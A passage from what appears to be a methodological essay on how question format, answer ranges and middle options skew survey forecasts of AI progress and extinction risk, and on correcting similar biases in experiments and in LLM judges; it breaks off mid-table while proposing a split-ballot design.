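The median probability for the moderate scenario was 50 percent in both surveys, even though LEAP's economists expected faster progress. Respondents may have assigned the middle option a round 50 percent and adjusted only the other two. Or the groups may have agreed about moderate progress while disagreeing about the extremes. This comparison does not test the effect of wording, because different economists took part and most of the economists' survey took place before LEAP's. Karger and colleagues consider both the choice of participants and the timing as possible reasons for the difference.

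Some of the survey's conclusions depend on the scenarios more than others. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from highly capable AI, and much less because they expected different rates of AI progress. That finding would probably hold even if the options had shifted everyone's probabilities for the three scenarios by a few points. The claim that the average economist puts 61.4 percent on moderate or rapid progress is more sensitive to the scenarios, because it depends directly on where the survey's authors set the boundary between slow and moderate.

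### Tests that have yet to appear

In the November 2025 exchange with Bouchard, Murphy wrote that LEAP included tests of how wording and survey format affect answers, and that the Forecasting Research Institute would publish more about them. The institute doesn't seem to have published any results by December 2026. It has continued to use scenarios, including in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, where forecasters estimated the chance of various harms under particular scenarios for AI progress.

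One newer question avoids the confusion that titotal identified. In the eighth survey, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. This made it clear that respondents should give a probability, not a percentage of people, although their answers still combined their expectations about AI and about the panel.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys, and suggests that surveying the same panel repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise. But repetition doesn't help with the problem Bouchard raised. If the slow scenario raises everyone's expectations by the same amount in each survey, the measured change between surveys will be accurate even though every forecast is too high.

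A split-ballot experiment, in which respondents randomly receive different versions of a question, would solve this. LEAP is large enough to run one. The middle half of experts predicted between 10 and 30 percent for the rapid scenario, which suggests a standard deviation of about 15 points. With roughly 170 experts in each group, the institute could probably detect a difference of about five points between a version with three scenarios and one with four.

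## Do estimates of AI timelines and extinction risk depend on how the question is asked?

The research group AI Impacts has included split-ballot experiments in its surveys of AI researchers since 2016. Its October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues is the best evidence on whether wording affects experts' forecasts of AI.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared in a journal in October 2025, almost two years after the preprint. The survey answers are now three years old, so they are better evidence about wording than about what researchers currently think. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its results don't seem to have appeared. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in July 2025 that the results should be out soon, in reply to a forum post asking for newer surveys, AlexChalk's *AI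 Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, which Grace wrote after the journal article came out, still lists the results as "coming soon".

### Naming a year or naming a probability

The survey asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents got fixed-probabilities questions and estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half got fixed-years questions and estimated the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone who saw a 50 percent chance within 20 years could say so in either format.

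Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 percent at 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group and at 34 years in the fixed-years group. This 17-year difference between formats is larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Over that year, which included the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast from both groups combined moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

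Nobody has explained this gap. The fixed-years questions may lead respondents to think 40 years is a reasonable time to wait, while the fixed-probabilities questions may make success seem inevitable by asking for a date by which it is 90 percent likely. Respondents could write "never", though, which the researchers counted as 100 million years. A bias toward 50 percent can't easily explain the gap, because shifting answers partway toward 50 percent raises low probabilities and lowers high ones but leaves 50 percent unchanged. The curve becomes flatter but still crosses 50 percent at about the same date.

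Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote in the preprint that they did not know which format was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. The published date of 2047 therefore combines two quite different forecasts. It also depends on how the analyst fits and averages the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines these choices.

The gap doesn't appear in every survey. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would be able to perceive and feel. It used the same two formats and found no significant difference in the median forecast (p = 0.88). This counts against using the AI Impacts result as a general correction, for example by doubling any timeline from a fixed-probabilities question.

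### All tasks or all jobs

AI Impacts asked another random group of 774 people when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast for a 50 percent chance was 2116, compared with 2047 for machines being able to do every task. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, since jobs are made up of tasks, but in all three surveys the forecast for jobs has been more than 60 years later than the forecast for tasks.

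But the two questions differed in more than one word. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the question about jobs had first predicted when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that occupation may have anchored them on a late date. The preprint suggests other explanations, including that people associate jobs but not tasks with physical work, or that they predicted when employers would adopt the machines, even though the question told them not to.

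Because respondents were assigned at random, we know that some of these differences affect their answers, but not which ones. Asking about all jobs before any particular job would show how much of the 69-year gap comes from the examples.

Neither comparison involves a middle option. But if the dates experts give can shift by decades when the question format or the preceding questions change, many experts probably don't have a firm date in mind, and the answer options could influence them too.

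### Four questions about catastrophe

AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all respondents also divided 100 percent among five possible long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" through "more or less neutral" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

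| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The 10 percent in the second row looks like a mistake in reasoning. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so extinction from losing control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. But the difference between the medians exaggerates the difference between the groups. In the first row, at least half the respondents answered 5 percent or less and 47 percent answered 10 percent or more, so at most 3 percent gave a number in between. The median therefore jumps from 5 to 10 once slightly more than half answer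 10 or more. In the second row 51 percent did, and a gap of four points between groups of this size could be chance.

Partition dependence could affect answers to the fourth question, where an equal split among the five outcomes would give each 20 percent. Under the formula used earlier, an equal split with weight a contributes a/5 to each answer. Someone who answers 5 percent for any outcome therefore gives the equal split a weight of at most a quarter, and someone who answers zero gives it no weight. About 36 percent of respondents answered zero for "extremely good", "extremely bad" or both. The five categories may have raised some estimates of catastrophe, but they can't have produced most of the answers by themselves.

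### Whether the survey assumes the danger

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe AI threatens humanity's existence. For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He would rather fund careful analysis of each risk.

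Dietterich is right that the assumption affects how to read an answer. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do. The researcher should answer 10 percent, even though they think the overall chance is 5 percent. However, only the five-outcome question makes this assumption. The medians for the three extinction questions were at least as high, so the assumption can't account for the headline figure.

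Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complained that it never specified how AI would cause extinction. One version of the question mentions a general cause, the loss of human control, and the answers to it were no lower. This only partly answers his complaint, because that version doesn't describe what the AI could do or when.

Grace replied to the critics that there should be at least one survey of whether AI researchers believe the risk is real. The survey also covered more than extinction, asking respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. In the FAQ, AI Impacts says that half the respondents rated everyday harms like this before seeing any mention of extinction.

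None of this rules out the subtler form of Dietterich's objection, which is that asking for the probability of extinction suggests to people that this probability is worth estimating. This is the information view applied to a whole question instead of its options. To test it, AI Impacts could first ask some respondents to describe AI's most important effects in their own words, and count how many mention extinction unprompted.

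If researchers who dislike the framing decline to answer, as Dietterich did, the results will overstate concern however carefully the questions are worded. Only 15 percent of those invited took part. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by offering payment and by describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. It also looked separately at respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI. They are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried, and their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5 percent.

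### Percentages and odds

All four questions asked for a percentage. A survey of the public suggests that the response format could matter far more than the differences in wording.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the risk from various threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

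The institute also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The table shows the median answers.

| Group | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
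|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, asked for a percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, asked for "1 in X" after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate given as a percentage is 750,000 times as high as the one given as odds for extinction from any cause, and 600,000 times as high for extinction from AI. No other change of wording or format in this section has nearly as large an effect.

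The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so it can't show which one lowered the answers. Readers discussing *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's post about the tournament, disagreed about this. One expected odds alone to lower the answers, because people usually see odds used for rare events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages used for events that could go either way, such as elections. Another thought the examples mattered more. The medians of 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million are close to the odds given for the newborn, which is consistent with anchoring. The examples may also have helped people by showing how widely probabilities below 1 percent can vary.

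Separating the two would take four groups, and the institute has data for only two of them.

| Answer format | No examples | Examples, some of them very rare |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% for AI | Not tested |
| "1 in X" | Not tested | 1 in 30 million for AI |

A fair test would also randomly assign people to the four groups. In the original study, people answered the second survey after the first, and some may have reconsidered or tried to give a different kind of answer.

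The result suggests at most that many members of the public have no particular number in mind. Some may believe only that extinction is possible but very unlikely, and could give either "2 percent" or "1 in 30 million" to express that. The result doesn't justify treating the lower figure as the public's real opinion. Superforecasters, who had months to think and are probably more comfortable with small probabilities, estimated the risk from AI at about 1 in 260, more than 100,000 times the public's 1 in 30 million.

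### Whether researchers' "5 percent" means something much smaller

If AI researchers respond to the format as the public did, their 5 percent might not mean much either. Grace gives four reasons in the FAQ to doubt that this is a big problem.

Grace first points out that someone who believed the risk was 0.0001 percent, and felt they had to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. This is a good answer to the idea that researchers had tiny estimates and rounded them up, but it doesn't address the possibility that they had no estimate until they saw the question. The public's median was 5 percent for extinction from all causes, and it is hard to believe that most of those people already had an estimate of 1 in 15 million and rounded it.

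The second argument is that many researchers gave answers of 10 percent, 50 percent or more. If 5 percent meant a minuscule chance, it is unclear what these higher answers would mean, and it would be odd for the true estimates to include many above 10 percent but few around 5. This makes it unlikely that a few confused respondents produced the result. But a wide spread of answers doesn't rule out a format effect, because a format can shift everyone's answers while leaving them in roughly the same order, as the television scales described earlier did.

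Third, Grace knows of only one study that has found the effect, and notes that even if it is real, the lower numbers may not be more reliable. Both points are fair, but the effect was large and nobody has tried to reproduce it with experts, so the test is worth running. AI Impacts describes its 5 percent figure as robust across question variants, but all of those variants asked for percentages, so comparing them can't reveal this problem.

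Finally, researchers who had thought a lot about AI risk gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest. They had probably come across more examples of other rare events and their probabilities, so if such examples permanently lowered people's estimates, theirs should have been much lower. This is the most relevant evidence in the reply, because it concerns the researchers themselves. But people who find the risk alarming are more likely to spend time thinking about it, which could hide a fall in their estimates. They are also more likely to have read other people's forecasts. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5 percent.

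AI Impacts found a 5 percent median among researchers who had barely thought about the subject, which suggests that worried volunteers didn't inflate the result. But if people who have hardly considered a question give the same number as people who have studied it, the number may come partly from how the question is asked.

The reply makes it implausible that most researchers who wrote 5 percent meant one in a million, but it doesn't rule out that they would have written 0.5 percent in another format. Grace and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, though expertise and mathematical training may weaken it. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute also expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If asking for odds lowered the specialists' estimate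 a thousandfold instead of 600,000-fold, 3 percent would become about 1 in 33,000.

Research on how to ask about very small probabilities has been slow to appear. The 2022 research plan *Improving judgments of existential risk* included a chapter on choosing methods for eliciting probabilities. Even so, the institute's employee wrote that the team had given little thought to this effect before the tournament and that its size surprised them. The employee added that a project on low probabilities was underway. The difficulty of forecasting unlikely events also came up in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the tournament's lead author. No one seems to have published a test that randomly assigns AI experts to answer in either percentages or odds.

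### Seven ranges at a Harvard talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard in March 2026, who answered one of the AI Impacts extinction questions by choosing among ranges. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

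The ranges were under 5 percent, 5–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80, 80–95 and above 95 percent. Before the talk, the median answer fell in the middle range, 40–60 percent, which the survey described as "roughly a coin flip". In 2023, AI researchers who wrote in their own number gave a median answer of 5 percent.

Several explanations fit this result better than a preference for the middle option. The most important is self-selection, since people who were already worried about AI had more reason to come. Another question on the same survey supports this explanation, and it had no probability ranges, so there was no middle range to choose. It asked, in the same words as earlier polls, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed, compared with 70 percent of US voters in 2023 and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates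 in 2024.

The audience and the researchers also answered different questions. Kestin and Soares told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who expects governments to step in could reasonably give a much higher probability under that assumption than without it. AI had also improved a great deal in the two and a half years between the surveys, and most of the audience were not AI researchers. Kestin and Soares mention all these differences, along with the change from written numbers to ranges, and don't claim to separate their effects.

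The median can fall in the middle range even when few people choose that range. Before the talk, 57 percent of the audience answered 40 percent or higher, and the other 43 percent chose one of the three lower ranges. The median would have fallen in the middle range even if only 7 of the 89 people had chosen it.

After the talk, the median rose to the 60–80 percent range, and about 31 of the 89 people were now below 40 percent. For the median to be above 60, no more than 44 people could be below 60, so at most about 13 people, or 15 percent, chose the middle range of 40–60. If people had picked among the seven ranges at random, 14 percent would have chosen it. So the audience did not cluster in the middle after the talk, even though the ranges had not changed.

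The average is misleading for a similar reason. Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range and got a mean of 50.5 percent before the talk. The seven midpoints average 50, so random answers would produce almost the same mean.

AI researchers don't always favor a middle range either. In the 2023 survey, they judged how likely it was that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices, picking from five ranges with even odds in the middle. Twenty percent chose the middle range, the same share an equal split would give, and 61 percent chose one of the two lower ranges.

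The Harvard ranges could still have raised the estimates. Five of the seven start at 20 percent or higher, and the lowest covers both a 4 percent risk and a one-in-30-million risk. On the information view, a person with no firm opinion might treat the ranges as a hint. A split-ballot experiment could measure this by having some respondents choose a range and others write a number.

### "Fifty-fifty" as a way of saying "don't know"

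People can also answer near the middle of a probability scale for reasons unrelated to the options offered. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that some people who answer 50 percent are using "fifty-fifty" as a figure of speech for "I don't know". Someone who says that a war has a 50 percent chance of breaking out may have no idea how likely it is, unlike someone who says that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads.

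*Fooling Yourself* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment. People sometimes changed their estimate to exactly 50 percent after receiving an uninformative clue, even when their earlier estimate had been far from 50. Random errors can't explain a cluster at exactly one number. Uncertainty about the right probability might, but it would ordinarily move an estimate only part of the way to 50. The experiment didn't measure how uncertain people felt, so it can't show how much of the pattern uncertainty explains.

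On an ordinary percentage scale, an answer of 50 can mean either "don't know" or a confident estimate in the middle. *Capturing Richer Information* (2020) tested a format that separates the two. Respondents draw an ellipse on a scale, and its width shows how uncertain they are.

Dreksler and colleagues' survey on subjective experience in AI contains some hints of fifty-fifty answers. It asked people to guess the median answers of AI researchers and of the public, and the guesses were often exactly 50 percent. People's own forecasts don't show this pattern clearly. The median AI researcher gave a 1 percent chance that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024, 25 percent by 2034 and 70 percent by 2100.

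| Who guessed, and about whom | Chance by 2034: guess | Actual | Year of 50% chance: guess | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers about researchers | 50% | 25% | 2049 or 2050 | 2050 |
| Researchers about the public | 50% | 30% | 2040 | 2050 |
| Public about researchers | 50% | 25% | 2035 | 2050 |
| Public about the public | 40% | 30% | 2050 | 2050 |

In the first row, researchers who had to give a percentage guessed twice the true figure for their colleagues, while those who had to give a year were almost exactly right. If researchers had just thought their colleagues expected faster progress, those giving a year should have guessed too early. We would expect this difference if some people used 50 percent to mean that they didn't know, because a year has no equivalent of "fifty-fifty".

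It is not strong evidence, though. A median of 50 doesn't show how many people answered 50, and people may have rounded to it as they round to 20 or 75. The year 2050 is also a round number, which could have made the guesses in the last column look better than they were. When guessing about the other group, people also gave a year that was too early, so they may really have believed that the other group expected faster progress.

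Fifty-fifty answers might explain an oddity in the AI Impacts survey. One question asked about the probability of "extremely bad" outcomes, which include extinction and perhaps other disasters, assuming that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Its answers should be at least as high as those to the general question about extinction or disempowerment. Instead, the mean was 9 percent for the "extremely bad" question and, as Kestin and Soares report, 16.2 percent for the general one.

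Suppose that a random 18 percent of respondents answered 50 percent to the extinction question because they didn't know, but gave their usual answers when dividing 100 percent among five outcomes. Their average would rise from 9 to 50 percent, which would raise the overall mean by 0.18 × 41, or about 7 points, to 16 percent. The share of respondents answering 10 percent or more would rise from 38 to 49 percent, close to the 47 percent that AI Impacts found.

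Other explanations also fit. The extinction question explicitly mentions disempowerment, which some people may have counted as merely "on balance bad" in the question with five outcomes. The extinction question also came at the end of the survey, after people had considered other risks. AI Impacts has published the anonymous answers, so anyone could check for middle-option bias by counting how many people wrote exactly 50 in each version.

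## Which corrections recover the underlying judgment?

Counting how many people wrote exactly 50 percent could reveal a bias in the AI Impacts survey, but it wouldn't show what they would have answered without the bias. To find that out, a researcher has to estimate the bias and subtract it, or change the question so that the bias matters less. Each method works on only some kinds of middle answer.

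### Estimating the pull of the middle row

Economists often measure people's attitudes to risk with a price list. Each row offers a choice between the same gamble and a sure amount of money, and the sure amount falls from row to row. In one list, the gamble was a 10 percent chance of $100 and a 90 percent chance of $50, worth $55 on average, and the seven sure amounts fell from $57.00 to $53.60. The row where a person switches from the sure money to the gamble shows roughly what the gamble is worth to them.

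Someone drawn to the middle of the list will switch near the fourth row, whatever amount is there. Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2018) tested this with 550 participants in *Measuring and Controlling for the Compromise Effect When Estimating Risk Preference Parameters*. They gave five groups lists with the same top and bottom rows but different amounts in between. People who switched at the fourth row seemed to like risk in one version, where the amount there was above $55, and looked cautious in another, where it was below $55.

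Each participant faced 64 lists, some of which involved losses. A standard analysis estimated loss aversion, meaning how many times more a loss counts than an equal gain, at 1.75 in one group and 1.06 in another. The second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from no loss aversion. Differences between the participants don't explain the gap, since the researchers had assigned them to the groups more or less at random.

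The researchers then added a term for the row. In their model, a person takes the sure amount when:

(value of sure amount − value of gamble) / s + c > random error

Here s sets how much the difference in value matters, and c depends only on the row. A positive c favors the sure money and a negative one favors the gamble. The seven values of c add up to zero, so the term doesn't favor either choice overall. The estimates of c fell from about +0.4 in the top row to nearly zero in the middle and −0.5 in the bottom row. This pattern pushes the switch toward the middle. For gambles over gains, the top row had the same effect as cutting the gamble's value by 18 percent, and the bottom row had the same effect as raising it by 23 percent.

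The model can separate this pull from a real attitude to risk because switching at the middle row implies different attitudes on different lists. A person with steady preferences should switch early on some lists and late on others. If they keep switching near the middle, the row's position is influencing their choices.

The next table uses figures from *Controlling for Compromise Effects Debiases Estimates of Preference Parameters* (Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015), an earlier working paper on the experiment. The table shows how much each estimate changed from one extreme version of the lists to the other. Curvature measures how quickly additional dollars lose their value. A perfect correction would reduce every change to zero.

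| Estimate | Change without the row term | Change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | −0.21 |
| Curvature for gains | +0.16 | +0.04 |
| Curvature for losses | +0.25 | −0.13 |

The term removed almost two-thirds of the change in loss aversion and most of the change in curvature for gains. For losses, the estimate moved in the opposite direction by half as much, though that could be chance. The corrected estimates are also less precise, which partly explains why the remaining changes are not significant at the 5 percent level.

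This method corrects for middle answers without identifying their cause. The amounts are listed in order, so the middle row is in the middle of both the page and the range. Beauchamp and colleagues also note that participants may have thought the experimenter designed the list so that a typical person would switch near the middle, which is the information view. They also assume that people have stable preferences for the model to recover.

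The figures of 18 and 23 percent apply only to this experiment. Participants marked just the point where they switched, which may have exaggerated the effect. Only the lists about gains involved real money. An AI survey with a single scenario question couldn't use the method, because the method needs many questions whose middle options imply different beliefs.

### Averaging over every order

Beauchamp and colleagues suggest that future experiments could shuffle the rows, though this would make the task harder for participants. Shuffling is easier with language models, which can answer the same question in every order.

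Suppose a model chooses among a cheap product L, a mid-priced product M and an expensive product H. It would like them equally without the two effects below, so each starts with a weight of 1. The model's probability of choosing a product is proportional to the product's weight. Being listed in the middle doubles a product's weight (centrality bias). Being between the other two in price and quality multiplies M's weight by 1.5 (a compromise effect). Each of the first three rows below covers two of the six possible listing orders.

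| Listed in the middle | L chosen | M chosen | H chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 44% | 33% | 22% |
| M | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| H | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| **Average of all six orders** | **29%** | **42%** | **29%** |

With no centrality bias, M would get 43 percent, so averaging has removed nearly all of that bias. The compromise effect remains because M costs more than L and less than H in all six orders.

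Taking the geometric mean of the odds, instead of averaging the shares, removes the centrality bias completely. M's odds against L are 3 to 1 when M is in the middle, 3 to 4 when L is, and 3 to 2 when H is. The cube root of 3 × 0.75 × 1.5 is exactly 1.5.

At temperature 0, the same model would always choose the product listed in the middle, because that position's weight of 2 is larger than M's 1.5. If each product were listed in the middle equally often, each would win a third of the time, which would hide the compromise effect. The researcher therefore needs probabilities or repeated answers at a higher temperature.

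Averaging also assumes that a position helps every option equally. In the tests on résumés and paint colors, the favored position depended on how good the options were. If being listed in the middle tripled M's weight but only doubled the others', M's odds against L would average 1.7 instead of 1.5, and the researcher would overestimate the compromise effect.

The number of possible orders grows from 6 for three options to 5,040 for seven. Rotating a seven-option list puts each option in every position with seven prompts, but each option keeps the same neighbors, except that it loses one when it is first or last.

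To cancel the compromise effect, the researcher has to change the options themselves. Replacing H with a product cheaper than L would make L the middle option, and if the effect is equally strong there, averaging the odds from the two sets would bring L and M back to even. No single set gives that answer. Beauchamp and colleagues make the same point about their lists, every version of which contains a compromise effect.

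The model can also score each option without seeing the others. This removes the compromise effect, which requires a choice set, but the scores may cluster together. GPT-5, for example, often gave equal scores to responses that it could tell apart when it compared them directly.

### Subtracting a preference for a label

If a model favors the letter B, a researcher can measure that preference once and remove it from later answers. Suppose that over many shuffled questions a model gives an average probability of 30 percent to A, 45 percent to B and 25 percent to C. On a new question it gives them 36, 40 and 24 percent. Dividing each figure by the letter's average gives 1.20, 0.89 and 0.96, or about 39, 29 and 31 percent after rescaling, so the model's answer changes from B to A.

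This calibration needs only one prompt for each new question, fewer than averaging does. It corrects a preference for a letter, or for a position if the letters always run in the same order. But it works only if the researcher can see the model's probabilities and the preference is similar on the new questions. Assuming a similar preference is risky for a model like GPT-4o-mini, whose position bias reversed between two studies.

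Shuffling the answer options in the calibration questions is essential. If B is always the moderate scenario, its high average may reflect a compromise effect or a belief that progress will be moderate. Dividing by that average would remove the belief along with any bias.

The same problem arises with rating scales. A judge may often give a 3 because most of the essays deserve one. Adjusting for how often it gives a 3 would then make its scores less accurate.

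### Changing the rubric or the judge

A better rubric can help with central tendency bias. In the clock-drawing study, giving GPT-5 scored examples reduced its average error by about a sixth, but the improvement was mostly at the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues suggest adjusting the scores afterward but have not tested this.

Such an adjustment can't separate drawings that received the same score. Changing every 1 to a 0 would correct the scores of drawings that GPT-5 had overrated, but it would also lower the score of every drawing that deserved a 1. An adjustment would work better if the judge also reported how likely it thought each score was, because that might show which 1s it was unsure about.

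Researchers can also train a judge to resist bias. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, had GPT-4o write flawed responses with tempting features, such as citations or a confident tone. For position bias, they listed the worse response first. They then rewarded small judges for choosing the better response. To test the judges, they introduced 12 kinds of bias into new pairs and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

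| Training | Correct verdicts that became wrong | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy with bias added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Ordinary judge training | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Training with biased examples | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |

Training on the biased examples roughly halved the share of overturned verdicts compared with ordinary training. But it lowered scores on four general tests of judging by about 1 to 4 percentage points.

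The last column is suspicious, though, because a judge that ignored citations should do about equally well whether or not a response has them, but this one was five points more accurate when the researchers had added a bias. The test usually gives the tempting feature to the worse response, so a judge that had learned to penalize citations would do very well on it. The training may therefore have replaced some biases with their opposites. The changed pairs may also have been easier, because the researchers often kept a pair only if a stronger model still preferred the better response after the change.

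The test for position bias also detects only a preference for the first response, because it starts with the better response in first place and then swaps the two. A judge like Claude Haiku 4.5, which strongly favored the second response in another study, could look almost unbiased. The 10.8 percent is an average over all 12 biases, so it doesn't show how much position bias fell.

None of the 12 biases is a preference for the middle. Researchers could extend the method to centrality bias by showing a judge three responses in every order. A compromise effect is harder to train away because a choice between price and quality has no correct answer to reward. Researchers could reward a model for keeping the same odds between products L and M whatever the third product is, but the model might then learn to ignore useful information about the market.

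### Changing a survey's options

A split-ballot experiment is most useful when the versions have something in common that the researcher can compare.

Suppose one group estimates a risk by choosing "below 1 percent", "1 to 10 percent" or "above 10 percent", and another chooses "below 10 percent", "10 to 50 percent" or "above 50 percent". Both sets have a boundary at 10 percent, so the share of people above it should be the same in both groups. If it is 25 percent in the first group and 55 percent in the second, the ranges have shifted the answers by 30 points. Changing the ranges in a survey is the same kind of test as changing the price lists for gambles. Adding an option, such as a stagnation scenario, tests whether the original set left out a view that people hold.

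Letting people type a number removes the middle range and any pull toward an equal split among ranges. It doesn't remove anchoring, and some people will still write 50 to mean that they don't know. In the AI Impacts survey, people typed their answers, but the answers still differed depending on whether they named a year or a probability. In the raw answers Adamczewski reports, the median date for a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task was 20 years away, but the median chance within 20 years was 30 percent.

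Examples of rare events may help people express a very low probability, or they may act as anchors. To find out which, researchers could keep the answer format the same and give two groups different examples. One group's list could end with a 1-in-1,000 event and the other's with a 1-in-10-million event. If the second group's estimates were thousands of times lower, the examples would be acting as anchors. If both lists lowered estimates to about the same level, the examples would more likely be helping people report a number they already had in mind.

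### Pooling two versions of a question

When two versions of a question give different answers, a researcher might average them. AI Impacts got 2047 when it asked about every task and 2116 when it asked about every job. Adamczewski treats these as two ways of asking the same thing and gives them equal weight, taking the median of respondents' fitted curves for each year instead of the average. The combined forecast reaches a probability of 20 percent in 2048, 50 percent in 2073 and 80 percent in 2103.

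The main argument for doing this is that readers otherwise notice only one of the results. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six of those gave only the earlier one, for tasks, and the other gave both that and the forecast for jobs.

But averaging two biased answers may not produce an unbiased one. Suppose experts would say 2060 if nothing about the question influenced them. The answer to the tasks question is then 13 years too early, and the answer to the jobs question is 56 years too late. Their midpoint is about 2082, which is 22 years too late and so further off than the tasks answer alone. If both questions biased answers in the same direction, the right date would not be between them.

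When Beauchamp and colleagues pooled all five versions of their price lists without the row term, they estimated loss aversion at 1.34, close to the corrected estimate of 1.31. But their pooled estimate of curvature for gains was 0.36, compared with a corrected estimate of 0.45. They think the similarities between the two sets of estimates are a coincidence that different lists would not have produced.

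Adamczewski acknowledges that some people might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" when it depends so much on the question, but replies that a useful summary requires some pooling. The survey's analysis, Adamczewski adds, already combines answers from people who named a year with answers from people who named a probability. This is a good defense of the 2073 date as a summary of what respondents wrote, but it doesn't make 2073 a better estimate of what they believe.

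A pooled median can also be an estimate that few respondents share. For the chance that machines can do every job by 2080 or 2100, many respondents' fitted curves are near zero and many others are near 100 percent, with fewer in between. Adamczewski sensibly recommends reporting the spread as well as the median. For 2048, the middle half of the combined forecasts runs from 1 to 60 percent.

### A design that separates the three explanations

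The following experiment could show why people favor a moderate scenario for AI progress. Everyone reads three scenarios for 2030 but is asked only whether slow or moderate progress is closer to what they expect. The third scenario, which respondents can't choose, is either stagnation or rapid progress. This design borrows from Simonson's test with the unavailable battery. If respondents could choose rapid progress, those who expect it would switch from the moderate scenario, and the shares would change even without any bias. The question asks what respondents themselves expect because, as titotal pointed out, asking what a panel will say mixes two forecasts.

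The researchers randomly vary three things:

- **The third scenario.** Rapid progress puts moderate in the middle of the range, and stagnation puts slow there.
- **Where it came from.** Half the respondents learn that an AI researcher picked the third scenario as a plausible future. (Two researchers who disagree could each pick one, so that this is true.) The other half watch a computer draw it at random.
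- **The order.** The three scenarios appear in all six orders equally often.

The outcome is the share of people who choose moderate over slow. Suppose this share would be 50 percent without any influence, and that any influence that exists moves it up or down by 10 points. The table shows the gap each explanation predicts, in percentage points. The first two columns of results compare people who saw the rapid scenario with people who saw stagnation. The last column compares people who saw moderate in the middle of the list with people who saw slow there.

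| Explanation | Gap by third scenario, researcher's pick | Gap by third scenario, random draw | Gap by place in the list |
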